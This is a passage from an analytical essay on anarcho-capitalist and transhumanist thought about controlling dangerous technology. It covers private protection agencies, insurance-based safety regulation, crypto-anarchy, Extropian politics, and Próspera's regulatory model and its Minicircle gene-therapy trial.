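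Suppose the arbitrator awards Alice $70,000. If the factory refuses to pay, its agency will no longer defend it, and Alice's agency may seize property worth that much. The factory's agency has a strong reason to accept this, because other agencies would stop arbitrating with an agency that ignored verdicts. If the arbitrator instead rules for the factory, Alice's agency owes compensation for the trouble it caused.

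Arbitrators would decide who pays after a leak, but rules to prevent leaks would come mostly from insurers. If the factory's agency also insures it against claims like Alice's, the agency has a good reason to inspect the tank, insist on a second wall around it, and charge the factory more or drop it as a customer if the owner refuses.

The system suits Alice's case, which has one victim, one culprit and a loss big enough to justify an investigation. If the leak instead did $50 of harm to each of 2,000 people who used 30 different agencies, no agency would gain much by investigating alone. The agencies could pool their claims, as lawyers now do in class actions, but that doesn't help if the harm far exceeds the factory's assets.

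### Could one agency take over?

Nozick thought competition between protection agencies would not last. Protection differs from most products because its quality depends on how strong the seller is compared with its rivals. If one agency usually wins its confrontations, the losers' customers have good reason to switch to it, which makes it stronger still. If two agencies are evenly matched, they will eventually tire of fighting and accept a common judge, which makes them parts of one legal system.

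Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, summarise the rest of his argument. The dominant agency may protect its clients from firms whose methods are risky, and may even outlaw those firms if it compensates them with protection of its own. It then becomes the minimal state he defended. Someone who worries about dangerous technology might welcome this, because a dominant agency could close a reckless laboratory that a weaker agency was protecting.

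Friedman replies that customers would leave an agency that settled disputes by fighting once the battles reached their homes. Judging by the performance of police forces, he also thinks an agency with a million customers would be far too big to be efficient, and he guesses that the United States would have closer to 10,000 agencies than three. But police performance is evidence of the best size for catching burglars, while Nozick's argument depends on the best size for winning a conflict with another agency. That size could be much larger.

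### Could the agencies combine?

Even if no single agency took over, the agencies might form a cartel. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that they probably would, because protection is what he calls a network industry, in which firms need good relations with their competitors. Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, gives the example of a bank, which can hardly launch a credit card on its own and so joins a network such as Visa. Most cartels collapse because members secretly cut prices or new firms undercut them all, but a network can expel the price-cutters and refuse to admit the new firms. Cowen, in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, adds that he would mind hiring a protection agency whose decisions other agencies ignored, though he doesn't mind shopping at a supermarket that is having a price war.

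Anarcho-capitalists expect protection agencies to act together against an agency that shelters murderers, but not against one that undercuts their prices. This is awkward because the same ability to cooperate could let them fix prices. Cowen and Sutter (1999) argue more generally, in *The Costs of Cooperation*, that the conditions which help people produce public goods also help businesses form cartels.

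Caplan answers that some boycotts are easier to keep up than others. An agency will avoid violent outlaws out of self-interest, because they might kill its employees. Boycotting a rival that is honest but charges less means giving up profitable business to help the rest of the industry, so each agency is tempted to cheat. He also thinks the network would be weak because most crime is local. Los Angeles might have 20 agencies that deal with each other constantly but hardly ever with agencies in Boston. *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham, 2003) develops the distinction between the two kinds of boycott, arguing that arbitration enforces itself but collusion does not.

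Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, think arbitration already takes a great deal of organisation, though they accept that collusion takes more. If two agencies, Able and Baker, have a dispute, each can press its customer's case or back down. Each would most like the other to back down, but would rather back down itself than fight. The dispute can therefore end peacefully with either agency backing down, including the one whose customer is the victim. Even in a peaceful society, Alice might never get her $70,000. To get decisions based on evidence, the agencies need an arbitrator they all respect, rules for choosing arbitrators, and a way to punish members who ignore them.

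Agencies can also use these arrangements to keep out competitors. Cowen and Sutter imagine a new agency called Young Guns. The established agencies refuse to arbitrate with it, so it must either fight over every dispute or keep backing down, and it loses customers either way. An established agency might not want to arbitrate with Young Guns anyway, because its own customers could leave if they saw it give way to a newcomer. Cowen and Sutter compare this to the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges formed in the early 1900s to make football less violent, and which later stopped its members from paying players. Those limits lasted for decades, and colleges began paying athletes directly only in 2025, after athletes had sued under antitrust law.

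That history lends some support to a compromise that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), private law subject to antitrust rules. These rules would make collusion harder, but whoever enforced them would need power over every agency and would be hard to tell apart from a state. An article from the Mises Institute argues that Cowen and Sutter overlook a different safeguard, ideology. People who saw taxation as robbery might well resist a cartel that tried to tax them. In that case, though, their protection would depend on their beliefs, and competition between agencies would not be enough.

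Caplan and Stringham seem right that agencies could arbitrate without immediately forming a cartel. Cowen and Sutter are more convincing about what might happen later. But to control dangerous technology, a stateless society would need the same power that they fear. In one of their examples, two-thirds of the agencies force a permissive agency to ban drugs by threatening to expel it. The same majority could force an agency to stop protecting a laboratory that breeds deadly viruses. Caplan's weak local networks would be less likely to turn into a government, but also less able to close a laboratory in another city.

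### Paying for shared protection

Arbitration deals with harm that one party does to another, but some kinds of protection are public goods. Suppose a bankrupt factory has left solvent drifting towards the groundwater that 1,000 households drink. A barrier would cost $50,000 and be worth $100 to each household. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $50 and have a net gain of $50.

But every household is tempted to free-ride, because it gains $100 if the others build the barrier without its help and only $50 if it pays its share. Unless its contribution determines whether the barrier gets built, each household does better by keeping its $50, so the town may never get a barrier worth twice its cost.

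Friedman discusses some voluntary solutions, using a dam as his example. An entrepreneur could draw up a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, so that nobody can count on the others to pay. But even if each of 1,000 households were independently 99 per cent likely to sign, the chance of all of them signing would be about 1 in 23,000. The entrepreneur could instead ask only the 600 keenest households for $84 each, which would raise enough money and leave each with a gain of $16. But then people have a reason to hide their keenness. In Friedman's valley, rice growers don't have to pay for the dam because they don't mind floods, so wheat farmers pretend to grow rice.

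The entrepreneur could also buy most of the property in secret, build the barrier and resell at a higher price. Reselling 600 of the houses would bring in $60,000 more than he paid for them, or $10,000 after the cost of the barrier. That leaves less than $17 a house to cover the expense of buying and selling, so the plan would fail here. It could work where the protection was worth far more compared with its cost.

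Friedman calls national defence "the hard problem". Around 1970 he estimated that a minimal defence of the United States would cost $20 billion to $40 billion a year and be worth about ten times as much, so even an imperfect scheme for funding it could work. But he thought a contract among 200 million people to pay for it was virtually impossible, and buying up the country would have cost about $100 billion in estate agents' commissions. He also rejected a proposal to have insurance companies pay for defence. An insurer that paid would have to charge more than a rival that contributed nothing, and the rival's customers would be just as safe. An insurer that paid to watch for new epidemics would have the same problem.

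He hoped that local organisations, charity and a sense of obligation might fill the gap, and noted that Americans were then voluntarily leaving about $2 billion a year in tips. If all this failed, he wrote, "I would not try to abolish that last vestige of government," though he would still regard it as a criminal organisation that was temporarily useful.

Friedman accepts that a stateless society might produce somewhat too little of other public goods. He thinks this is a fair trade for having no government that could expand into the rest of life. That view is reasonable for dams but much harder to accept for pandemics, where too little protection could lead to millions of deaths.

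### Iceland, boilers and electrical fires

Friedman's main historical example is medieval Iceland. From about 930 until the 1260s, when the Icelanders submitted to the king of Norway, they had a legislature and courts but no king, army or police. A farmer had to attach himself to a chieftain, but he could choose which one and could switch. Chieftains could buy and sell their positions. Victims or their families had to prosecute offenders themselves. Someone too weak to do so could transfer the claim to a stronger person, much as Alice might sell hers to her agency. If the loser refused to pay, the court could make him an outlaw, and anybody could then lawfully kill him.

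This shows that people can enforce court judgments for centuries without public police. But one legislature made the law for the whole island, so this was not a market in law. Neighbours also shared part of a farmer's losses from fire and cattle disease, but where people lived determined which district they belonged to. The system eventually failed in roughly the way Nozick's argument suggests. By the early thirteenth century a handful of families controlled most of the chieftaincies, and they fought each other for decades. Friedman answers that even in those last violent decades, the rate of killing was about the same as the murder rate in the modern United States. His comparison makes the collapse look less terrible, but it doesn't show that competition could have prevented it.

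Boiler insurance comes closer to a private system for controlling dangerous technology. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, although federal law already required inspections of passenger steamboats. The next year, Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers examined the boilers it insured and could refuse to cover unsafe ones. Boiler insurers came to spend much more on inspections than on claims, because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. But they could inspect only the boilers of owners who bought insurance. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905, Massachusetts made boiler standards compulsory. Other states followed, using a code that engineers had written, and many let insurers' employees do the legally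 required inspections.

Fire insurers also paid for the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which the engineer William Merrill started in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Manufacturers wanted its label because insurers and buyers trusted it, and at first no law required it. Cities later wrote private electrical codes into law, and federal rules now require many kinds of workplace electrical equipment to have a recognised laboratory's approval.

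Both businesses relied on public courts from the beginning to enforce their contracts and, in the laboratory's case, to punish people who forged its label. An anarcho-capitalist could reply that private courts would do this just as well. The boiler and electrical cases are still good evidence that private inspectors can write and improve technical rules, and people who propose insurance and private auditors for AI often cite them. The cases are weaker evidence about rare disasters, because boilers exploded hundreds of times a year in the United States around 1900. Insurers therefore had many chances to learn which designs were dangerous, and a single explosion seldom threatened to bankrupt them.

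### Enforcement by code

In the 1990s some libertarians, who called themselves cypherpunks, hoped that software would make most of this machinery unnecessary. Their best-known theorist was Timothy May, a former Intel physicist. May expected strong encryption to let people trade without revealing who or where they were. He thought governments would then be unable to tax or regulate their trade, and nobody could force them into a bargain without knowing whom to threaten. He called the result crypto-anarchy. In 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai, who proposed an early digital currency, described it as a community where "the threat of violence is impotent because violence is impossible".

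Anonymous traders still need some reason to keep their promises, and self-executing or "smart" contracts are meant to give them one. A smart contract is a program that holds money and releases it when certain conditions are met. A factory could deposit $100,000 in one that automatically paid the neighbours whenever a sensor in the river detected too much solvent. Alice would then not need an agency to seize the factory's property. But somebody would still have to choose the sensor, check that the factory hadn't moved it upstream, and decide what to do if it broke.

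In a draft paper, *No Mods, No Masters*, the law professors Benjamin Sobel and James Grimmelmann (2025) argue that human government always returns in cases like this. They place crypto-anarchism in a long line of libertarian attempts to escape the state, from artificial islands to startup cities such as Próspera in Honduras. Their best example is the DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts and announced in 2016 that its code would override any description of the code in ordinary language. Soon afterwards someone used a bug to move cryptocurrency worth tens of millions of dollars from the fund into their own account. The code allowed this, so a strict believer in government by code had to say that it wasn't theft. Leading developers of Ethereum, the network the fund ran on, met in an online chat and persuaded exchanges to stop trading. The network then split into a version that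 reversed the transfer, which most users chose, and one that let it stand.

Sobel and Grimmelmann think that any online community above a moderate size will have disputes, and that only a bureaucracy can settle large numbers of them. In their view, different communities therefore keep developing bureaucracies, much as unrelated sea creatures keep evolving into crabs. Even the cypherpunks accepted that the manager of their mailing list might have to remove someone who wouldn't stop ranting. Parler, a social network that promised to permit anything the First Amendment protects, soon deleted lawful posts it found too rude or obscene. Facebook's early moderators deleted whatever made them feel bad, but by 2024 its parent company had about 15,000 people reviewing content under detailed rules.

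These examples convincingly show that people are needed to interpret rules and settle disputes. They weaken the case for crypto-anarchism more than the case for anarcho-capitalism, because Friedman's agencies and courts would also have clerks and procedures. He objects to a ruler whom people can't leave, and Ethereum users who disliked the majority's decision could keep using the original version. Neighbours of a leaking factory can't separate in this way because they share the same water and air.

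Anonymity is a further problem for any system that relies on making people pay for harm. Alice's agency can find a factory, but it may have no way to find someone who uses an encrypted network to sell instructions for making a deadly virus, and then no agency, insurer or court can make the seller pay. May understood that his system, crypto-anarchy, would protect such people. He admitted that it would allow trade in national secrets and stolen goods, and even "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion", but he thought governments could only delay it.

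## Why were early transhumanists libertarians, and what divided them?

Some cypherpunks also belonged to the Extropians, a group of futurists in California who organised the first transhumanist movement. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. The Extropians hoped to stop ageing, improve their brains and perhaps move their minds into computers. Most were libertarians, and some wanted no state at all.

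### From self-ownership to morphological freedom

If you own your body, you may change it as you like. Transhumanists call this right morphological freedom. The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg (2013) defended it as an extension of self-ownership in *Morphological Freedom*, a paper that began as a talk in Berlin in 2001. The right would cover a tattoo, a brain implant or a drug that slows ageing. It also includes the right to refuse all of these, so a government that made enhancement compulsory would violate it. Libertarians understand morphological freedom as a right to be left alone, which doesn't require anyone else to pay for the implant.

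In a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, Sandberg said that "it is never acceptable to overrule" this right, whatever the social circumstances. That claim is too strong even for a libertarian. A man who redesigned his immune system to carry a deadly virus without falling ill would have altered only his own body, but he would endanger everyone he met, and the disputes about viruses in laboratories would apply to him as well.

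Self-ownership is even less help with children, because a parent who edits an embryo's genes is altering somebody else's body. The edit may also pass to later generations, which is one of the journalist Sarah Sloat's objections in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*. The child can't consent to the edit, but can't consent to inheriting a preventable disease either. Libertarians usually reply that somebody has to decide and that parents will decide better than officials. This is sensible, but it rests on a judgment about parents, so it does little to defend a parent's right to choose an edit that will probably harm the child.

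Enhancement can also put pressure on people who don't want it. Suppose 200 students compete for 100 places at a medical school, and a memory drug goes on sale for $1,000. Each student has a reason to take it. If they all do, they spend $200,000 in total and there are still only 100 places. Nobody has used force, so on libertarian principles the students have no more of a complaint than Rothbard's razor-blade maker had against a better blade. Yet they might all have preferred a rule against the drug. If the drug also makes them better doctors, their patients gain and the money isn't wasted, so the case for such a rule depends on what the enhancement does besides helping people compete.

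### The Extropians

The group was founded by Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student and an early promoter of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, by the sociologist James Hughes (2002), reports that O'Connor moved to the University of Southern California in 1988 and renamed himself Max More to remind himself always to improve. He and another student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy*, a word they used for the opposite of entropy. In the first issue, they listed libertarian politics among the magazine's topics. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992.

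The Extropians saw the state as a threat to their plans for themselves, but they also had a theory about why it should not interfere, which came from More's *Order Without Orderers* (1991). More argued that because transhumanists wanted powerful technologies that would change society enormously, they had to think about suitable limits on how they pursued their goals. He proposed respect for spontaneous order as that limit.

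More reasoned that nobody can design and control an order more complex than he or she can understand, but that an undesigned order has no such limit. His examples included Hayek's account of prices; the brain, which works without a central processor; and the Game of Life. In this computer model, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, and elaborate moving patterns appear that the rules don't specify. In More's view, socialists and believers in a creator made the same mistake of assuming that order needs a designer. He suggested that this might be why so many Extropians were atheists who favoured free markets.

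He concluded that no government should plan the next stage of humanity. Officials had failed at planning industry, and he expected them to do no better at planning changes to the human body. People should instead experiment on themselves, share what they learned, and leave others free to develop in their own way. He wanted to abolish the legal barriers to such experiments, beginning with the US Food and Drug Administration. (Some transhumanists have since looked for gene therapy under lighter rules in Próspera.) Parents would choose their children's genes without government control. But he wanted property rights that made parents bear the social costs of having children, and he would start by ending the tax subsidies for education and the welfare benefits that encourage large families.

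Max More even expected longer lives to make people more honest, because cheating a neighbour would be less tempting if you had to deal with him for another 500 years.

More's examples show that complicated order can arise without a designer, but not that the order will be good. Evolution also produced parasites, cancer and the ageing he hoped to abolish. By his own account, a market works well only if people respect each other's rights to life and property, and wild animals have no such rights. His political argument therefore depends on having the right rules, which the analogy with nature doesn't provide.

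More left open whether enforcing the rules required a state. Bell (1991) argued that it didn't in *Privately Produced Law*, published in the same issue of the magazine. Socialism had just collapsed in Eastern Europe, and nearly everyone there agreed on privatising farms, steel mills and shipyards. Bell proposed privatising law as well. In *Polycentric Law*, he set out the historical case for overlapping private jurisdictions that compete for customers. His main example was Anglo-Saxon customary law, and he argued that private law had survived even after states came to dominate Europe's legal systems.

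Bell later pointed to the growth of private arbitration. The American Arbitration Association handled 35,156 cases in 1975 and 62,423 in 1995, as businesses tried to avoid the delays and costs of public courts. This is good evidence that people will pay for private judges, but weaker evidence that private law can replace the state, because most parties to arbitration have agreed to it in a contract and American courts enforce the result.

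Transhumanists had a particular reason to be careful with privately produced law. The programmer Hal Finney (1997) pointed out on the Extropians' email list that such law might not turn out libertarian. If most people despise some freedom, the few who want it may be unable to afford it. Suppose a million people would each pay $20 a year for a law against editing embryos, while 10,000 hopeful parents would each pay $1,000 a year for a law that allowed it. In a market for law like Friedman's, the opponents would outbid the parents by $20 million to $10 million, and the ban would probably win.

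### How "Spontaneous Order" became "Open Society"

More summarised the group's shared beliefs in a short manifesto, *The Extropian Principles*, which he revised every few years. The fifth principle in version 2.6 (More, 1996) was "Spontaneous Order", which he defined as support for "decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes". He wrote that the free market embodied this principle, and claimed that humanity was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system in which autonomous agents share power.

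In version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) replaced this with "Open Society", meaning "social orders that foster freedom of speech, freedom of action, and experimentation". He added support for the rule of law, removed the praise of free markets, and no longer listed democracy among the things to outgrow. He wrote that Extropians did not treat any particular laws or economic structures as ultimate ends, and that an open society could contain bureaucracies and strict private communities as long as people were free to leave them. He still rejected coercive control by experts and recommended Hayek and David Friedman to his readers.

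More's messages to the email list show that he had two reasons for the change. The first was that the old term was confusing. In August 1996, he wrote that most people couldn't understand it without a background in theory, and that it might suggest Extropians liked every spontaneous order and its results. Members had just been arguing about whether governments, which nobody designed as a whole, were spontaneous orders. More thought a government could result from a kind of spontaneous order without being one. Another member, Sarah Marr, asked whether he was reserving the term for orders he approved of. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had trouble seeing why the idea was central. More planned to call the principle "Self-Ownership" instead, but he still listed free markets as part of it.

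More's second reason concerned markets. In September 1998 he was circulating a draft that kept "Spontaneous Order" and endorsed markets more openly than before. He defended this as one of the things that set Extropians apart from other transhumanists. On 11 October he wrote that he still believed markets were usually the best way to organise things, but no longer wanted to make that belief essential. He was replying to J. Maxwell Legg, a member who had proposed an economy without money. More thought such an economy would be acceptable if it worked and preserved freedom and experiment, but that "a Stalinist transhumanism" would not be. He announced the new wording ten days later.

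Hughes, who misdates the change to 2000, sees it as a response to critics and to the growing number of transhumanists who weren't libertarians. More's messages partly support this, since he credited comments from members. But the new version also followed from his own theory that nobody can foresee the best social arrangements, which gave him little reason to write one of them into a statement of principles. Elaine Walker (2000), in *v2.5 vs v3.0*, told the list that she had been chanting the old principles for years and found the new ones tame and too politically correct.

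### Safety, access and the vote

By then transhumanists had a second organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom organised in 1997 for people who shared the Extropians' hopes but not necessarily their politics. Leading Extropians, including More, helped to write its founding documents. The documents warned that advanced technology might wipe out intelligent life, and called for a society able to carry out responsible decisions. They also admitted that only the richest might be able to afford the first treatments to raise intelligence. They suggested that a society that found this unacceptable could tax the rich and provide free services, perhaps including genetic enhancement.

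Hughes, who became the association's executive director, argued that a commitment to liberty alone neglects safety and equal access. He wrote that Extropians generally dismissed possible catastrophes as easy to fix or worth the risk. This is slightly unfair to More, who favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" in both versions of his principles. But More didn't explain who would stop a careless developer. A 1995 profile in the Ottawa Citizen reported that he proposed privatising the air to deal with pollution.

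On access, Hughes complained that libertarian transhumanists cared little about people who stayed as they were. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, a member of the Extropians' board, who thought the social effects of robots hardly mattered because humans would fall behind anyway "like the second stage of a rocket".

Hughes set out his alternative in the book *Citizen Cyborg*. He wanted democratic governments to regulate the new technologies for safety and to provide enhancement through public health care. He also wanted United Nations agencies to control the technologies' health and environmental risks worldwide, and the UN to be able to tax companies and countries.

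Ronald Bailey, a science writer, answered Hughes in Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*. Bailey argued that liberal democracy began as an attempt to keep questions about the ultimate meaning of life out of politics. Citizens don't get to vote on whom their neighbours sleep with or what they read, and he thought they shouldn't vote on technologies that deal with birth and death either, because a majority might well ban them. He pointed out that social democracies Hughes admired already had such bans. Germany prohibited the creation of embryonic stem cell lines, and Britain outlawed some tests that would let parents choose among embryos, while private research in these areas remained legal in the United States. He added that elected politicians, not corporations, had ordered the sterilisation of tens of thousands of Americans in the name of eugenics.

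Bailey's argument is convincing for adults who alter their own bodies at their own risk, but most of his examples of bad laws concern embryos, and his opponents deny that decisions about embryos are private. He says little about whether regulation and public provision could work without bans. A government can require a safety test without judging the meaning of life, and it can pay for one enhancement without forbidding people to buy another. Bailey could reply that once taxpayers are paying, voters will want to decide which enhancements deserve the money.

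Libertarians have also disagreed about transhumanism. In 2017 Zoltan Istvan, a novelist who had run for president for the Transhumanist Party and was seeking the Libertarian nomination for governor of California, argued that radical science would thrive if government left it alone. Kai Weiss, a researcher at a free-market institute in Vienna, called transhumanism "an abomination of human evolution". Bailey replied in Reason's *Transhumanism and Libertarianism Are Entirely Compatible* that Weiss had offered no argument against the technologies. But Weiss had conceded that the state shouldn't prohibit them, so the two men differed only about whether enhancement is a good idea. Bailey disagreed more sharply with Istvan, who had proposed licensing reproduction to prevent overpopulation. Bailey called that proposal authoritarian, which it is by libertarian principles.

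### Anarchists against states and corporations

The American anarchist William Gillis (2020), in *Anarchy and Transhumanism*, rejects both Hughes's regulators and the corporations that libertarians would leave free. He argues that people should seek more freedom over their bodies for the same reason that they seek more freedom in society. In his view, states restrict both kinds of freedom, and so do companies that monopolise research. Like Kinsella, he opposes intellectual property, which he blames for slowing technology. He thinks that big corporate hierarchies are wasteful and that state violence sustains them.

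Anarcho-capitalists would agree with much of this, but they expect large firms to exist without a state. The early car industry supports that expectation, since the advantages of size that Klepper found there would remain if governments disappeared.

Gillis also expects new technology to favour attackers, because an attacker needs to find only one way in while a defender has to guard every one. In his view, minorities will therefore be able to resist anyone who tries to rule them, so everybody will in effect have a veto and people will have to settle disputes by consensus. He thinks any attempt to control from above how people use their tools would require an extremely authoritarian state.

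Gillis may be right about how oppressive such control would be. But if attack becomes easier than defence, murderers as well as rebels can exploit that. If everyone has a veto, so do Nielsen's 8,000 most dangerous people, and Gillis doesn't explain how a consensus would restrain someone who wants to kill everybody else.

### How many transhumanists are libertarians?

Surveys show that libertarians were a majority among the Extropians but not among transhumanists in general. In a poll of the Extropians' email list in February and March 2002, 56 per cent called themselves libertarian or chose "anarchist/self-governance", according to Hughes, who doesn't report how many people answered. Another 15 per cent held other alternative political views, mostly minarchist. More than 80 per cent of the respondents were men, and more than half were under 30.

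The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Hughes and Bostrom founded, surveyed its readers in 2013 and got more than 400 replies. Respondents could choose several labels, and 48 per cent called themselves "technoprogressive", a label for people who want both new technology and democratic control of it. Among the technoprogressives, 69 per cent also picked a liberal or social democratic label and 34 per cent a radical left one. Only 14 per cent picked a label from the libertarian right, including 3 per cent who chose anarcho-capitalist.

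Both groups volunteered to answer, and readers of a think tank founded partly to promote Hughes's views would be expected to lean left, so the two surveys can't show how opinion changed between 2002 and 2013. The second, the IEET survey, does show that the political split isn't about enhancement itself. In it, 61 per cent of technoprogressives thought parents should be able to choose traits such as their children's intelligence, compared with 37 per cent of the other respondents.

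Jesse Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reported that only 46 per cent of respondents to an earlier World Transhumanist Association survey believed that humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds, who gives no sample size, took this to mean that a majority expected serious conflict, but some of the other 54 per cent may have been unsure. Still, the figure suggests that Hughes was not alone in worrying about a divided society.

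### An expensive enhancement that gets cheaper

Many people fear that enhancement will make the rich permanently superior to everyone else. Suppose a brain treatment goes on sale for $100,000 and raises each buyer's earnings by a fifth. If its price then falls by 20 per cent a year, it will cost about $51,000 after three years and $8,600 after eleven.

Libertarians predict that the rich will pay to develop the treatment and take the risks of the first version, and that competition will then make it better and cheaper for everyone else. Hughes has accepted part of this argument, in a passage that Bailey quotes. Ordinary people might not have to wait eleven years. Someone who earns $50,000 would gain $10,000 a year from the treatment, so after three years they could borrow the $51,000 and repay it from the extra income in a little over five years, or somewhat longer with interest. The British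 futurist David Wood, who favours the technoprogressive side, grants in *Four political futures* (2015) that falling prices can spread a technology quickly. The share of Americans with smartphones rose from 18 per cent in 2009 to 64 per cent in 2014.

Technoprogressives predict that the early lead will matter even if the price falls. A buyer who already earns $200,000 gains $40,000 a year, or $440,000 by the time the price reaches $8,600. Subtracting the cost of the treatment leaves $340,000 to spend on the next enhancement. If companies keep inventing new ones, poorer people may eventually get each of them, but always years late.

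A libertarian can accept that prediction and see no injustice in it, since nobody stole anything and everyone ends up better off than before. Technoprogressives also care about the gap, because the people who are ahead may get the best jobs and the most political influence. The libertarian answer is also weaker if the treatment works only before birth, because a lower price in eleven years won't help a child born this year.

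Public provision would help that child, but treating a million people at launch would cost $100 billion, compared with $8.6 billion eleven years later, and would expose all of them to undiscovered side effects. A government could reduce the cost by starting with the poorest families, but it would still be buying the treatment when it was most expensive and least tested.

The price may not fall as it did for smartphones. Wood quotes the head of the drug company Bayer, who said that it had developed Nexavar, a cancer drug, "for western patients who can afford it". In 2012 India allowed a local company to make the drug without Bayer's agreement and sell it for about 3 per cent of Bayer's price. Technoprogressives can cite this as a case where a government made a treatment affordable. Libertarians who oppose patents can reply that a government had kept it expensive by granting Bayer a monopoly.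 But both sides still have to explain who would have paid for the drug's trials if Bayer had expected to sell it at the Indian price everywhere.

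## What has happened where these ideas were tried?

No modern country has replaced its government with competing protection agencies, so the evidence comes from partial experiments. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, uses insurers in place of most regulators. In Argentina, President Javier Milei, who calls himself an anarcho-capitalist, has used an ordinary government to shrink the state and try to attract AI companies.

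### Choosing your own rules

According to The New Republic's *The Island Where People Go to Cheat Death*, Próspera began in 2017 as a for-profit venture whose backers include the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman. It is still small, with a resort, a golf course, a residential tower and shared offices. *Insurance to Assess Regulatory Risk in Prospera*, an online post by a supporter, traces Próspera's law to Ulex, an open-source legal system developed by Tom Bell, who had co-founded the Extropians' magazine.

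Most businesses in Próspera may do as they like as long as they carry liability insurance and injure nobody. Businesses in regulated industries such as medicine and finance must also choose which rules to follow. Frazee's *The Role of Regulatory Insurance for Traditionally Regulated Industries*, part of Próspera's guide for newcomers, explains the options. A clinic may adopt the rules of any of thirty countries, including the United States and Honduras, and follow them as if it operated there. If it chose Houston, it would have to meet federal, Texan and city rules. Because Houston's inspectors have no reason to visit Próspera, the clinic might hire a retired inspector to swear that it would have passed an inspection.

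The clinic may instead write its own rules, if it can persuade Próspera's council that they protect people's legal rights at least as well as the other options. It may operate under them while the council decides. Few financial businesses seem to have had their own rules approved, since Próspera lists only one self-designed set as adopted in finance. A clinic that wants no rulebook can rely on the common law of contracts and injuries, but it then owes three times the damage if it wrongfully hurts someone. Its owners may have to pay part of that themselves.

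Whichever rules the clinic chooses, an insurer enforces them. Frazee, in *Regulatory Environment*, describes regulators in Próspera as "insurance providers, not bureaucratic agencies". The insurer scores the clinic's risk from D-- to A++ and can attach conditions to the policy. The clinic pays an expert, usually every quarter, to certify that it is complying, and the insurer's auditor makes random checks at least once a year. If the insurer cancels the policy, the clinic has to stop work. A private arbitrator hears disputes, and the loser pays the winner's legal costs.

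Boiler insurers in nineteenth-century America played a similar role, but they didn't also own the town where their customers operated. Próspera's own insurer was the only one selling policies when The New Republic's reporter visited, according to Niklas Anzinger, an entrepreneur who runs a longevity community there. A clinic that dislikes the insurer's conditions therefore can't buy from another insurer in the zone, though it can challenge a refusal in arbitration. Frazee himself calls the insurer "quasi-governmental". Próspera has shown that an insurer can do a regulator's job, but it hasn't yet tested whether competing insurers would do it well.

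The required insurance cover can also be small. Próspera's annual loss limits for farming, construction and food businesses start at $60,000, which would cover little of the harm if a building collapsed on several people.

### A $25,000 injection

Próspera's best-known product is a gene therapy from Minicircle, a company in Austin, Texas. The injection contains plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry instructions for making a protein called follistatin. Follistatin suppresses another protein that limits muscle growth. The company hopes that healthy people who make more follistatin will grow stronger and perhaps live longer.

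Minicircle tested the injection on 43 people between August 2022 and August 2023. The trial's registry entry, copied by MedPath, uses the Extropians' vocabulary, listing "openness to morphological change" among the entry requirements. Participants gave blood before the injection and again three months later. News2Share (2023) met the first six participants, one of whom was an investor in the company. The injection then went on sale from $25,000, and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, famous for his attempts to stop ageing, took it, as Royle (2023) reported in *Bryan Johnson is being used as a human guinea pig*.

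American regulators normally require evidence that a drug works before a company may sell it, while Próspera lets a company start selling once it has shown that the product is safe. This safety requirement was not demanding here, because a treatment that seriously harmed one person in 20 would still have about a 1 in 9 chance of seriously harming none of the 43 participants.

Minicircle self-published favourable results after three months, but by 2025 it had published no data in a peer-reviewed journal. The trial had no placebo group, so nobody can tell whether any extra muscle came from the injection or from something else, such as participants exercising more because they expected it to work. Leigh Turner, a health ethicist, objected that the board that approved the trial belonged to the clinic selling the treatment. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had written favourably about Próspera,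 later called Minicircle "either confused or fraudulent".

Mac Davis, Minicircle's co-founder, answers that the company measured bone density and muscle mass as well as follistatin, that the ethical review was similar to an American one, and that trial participants paid nothing. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan defends the wider approach, arguing that people may take whatever medicine they like, just as they may refuse it. Like other critics of drug regulators, she blames the regulators for deaths caused by delay. Alex John London, a philosopher who studies drug trials, thinks the main obstacle is that the science is hard. He points out that American developers already choose the patients, dose and disease for their own trials, so when a drug fails, it fails under conditions its developer chose to suit it.

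Flanigan's argument from rights is strong for adults who understand what they are buying, but it does less to justify selling a treatment when buyers can't find out whether it works. Insurance doesn't solve this problem, because an insurer faces a large claim when an injection injures someone but usually none when it does nothing. Insurers therefore have much less reason to require a trial with a placebo group than to require clean needles.

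Próspera has claimed that companies can reach the market there 10 to 100 times faster than in the United States. A former Minicircle founder said that the clinic's board took only weeks to approve a trial. But by March 2025 companies had completed just two trials in Próspera, which Anzinger blamed on political uncertainty and a shortage of laboratories. The founder of a rare-disease company visited but decided against running trials there because he expected American regulators to reject the data.

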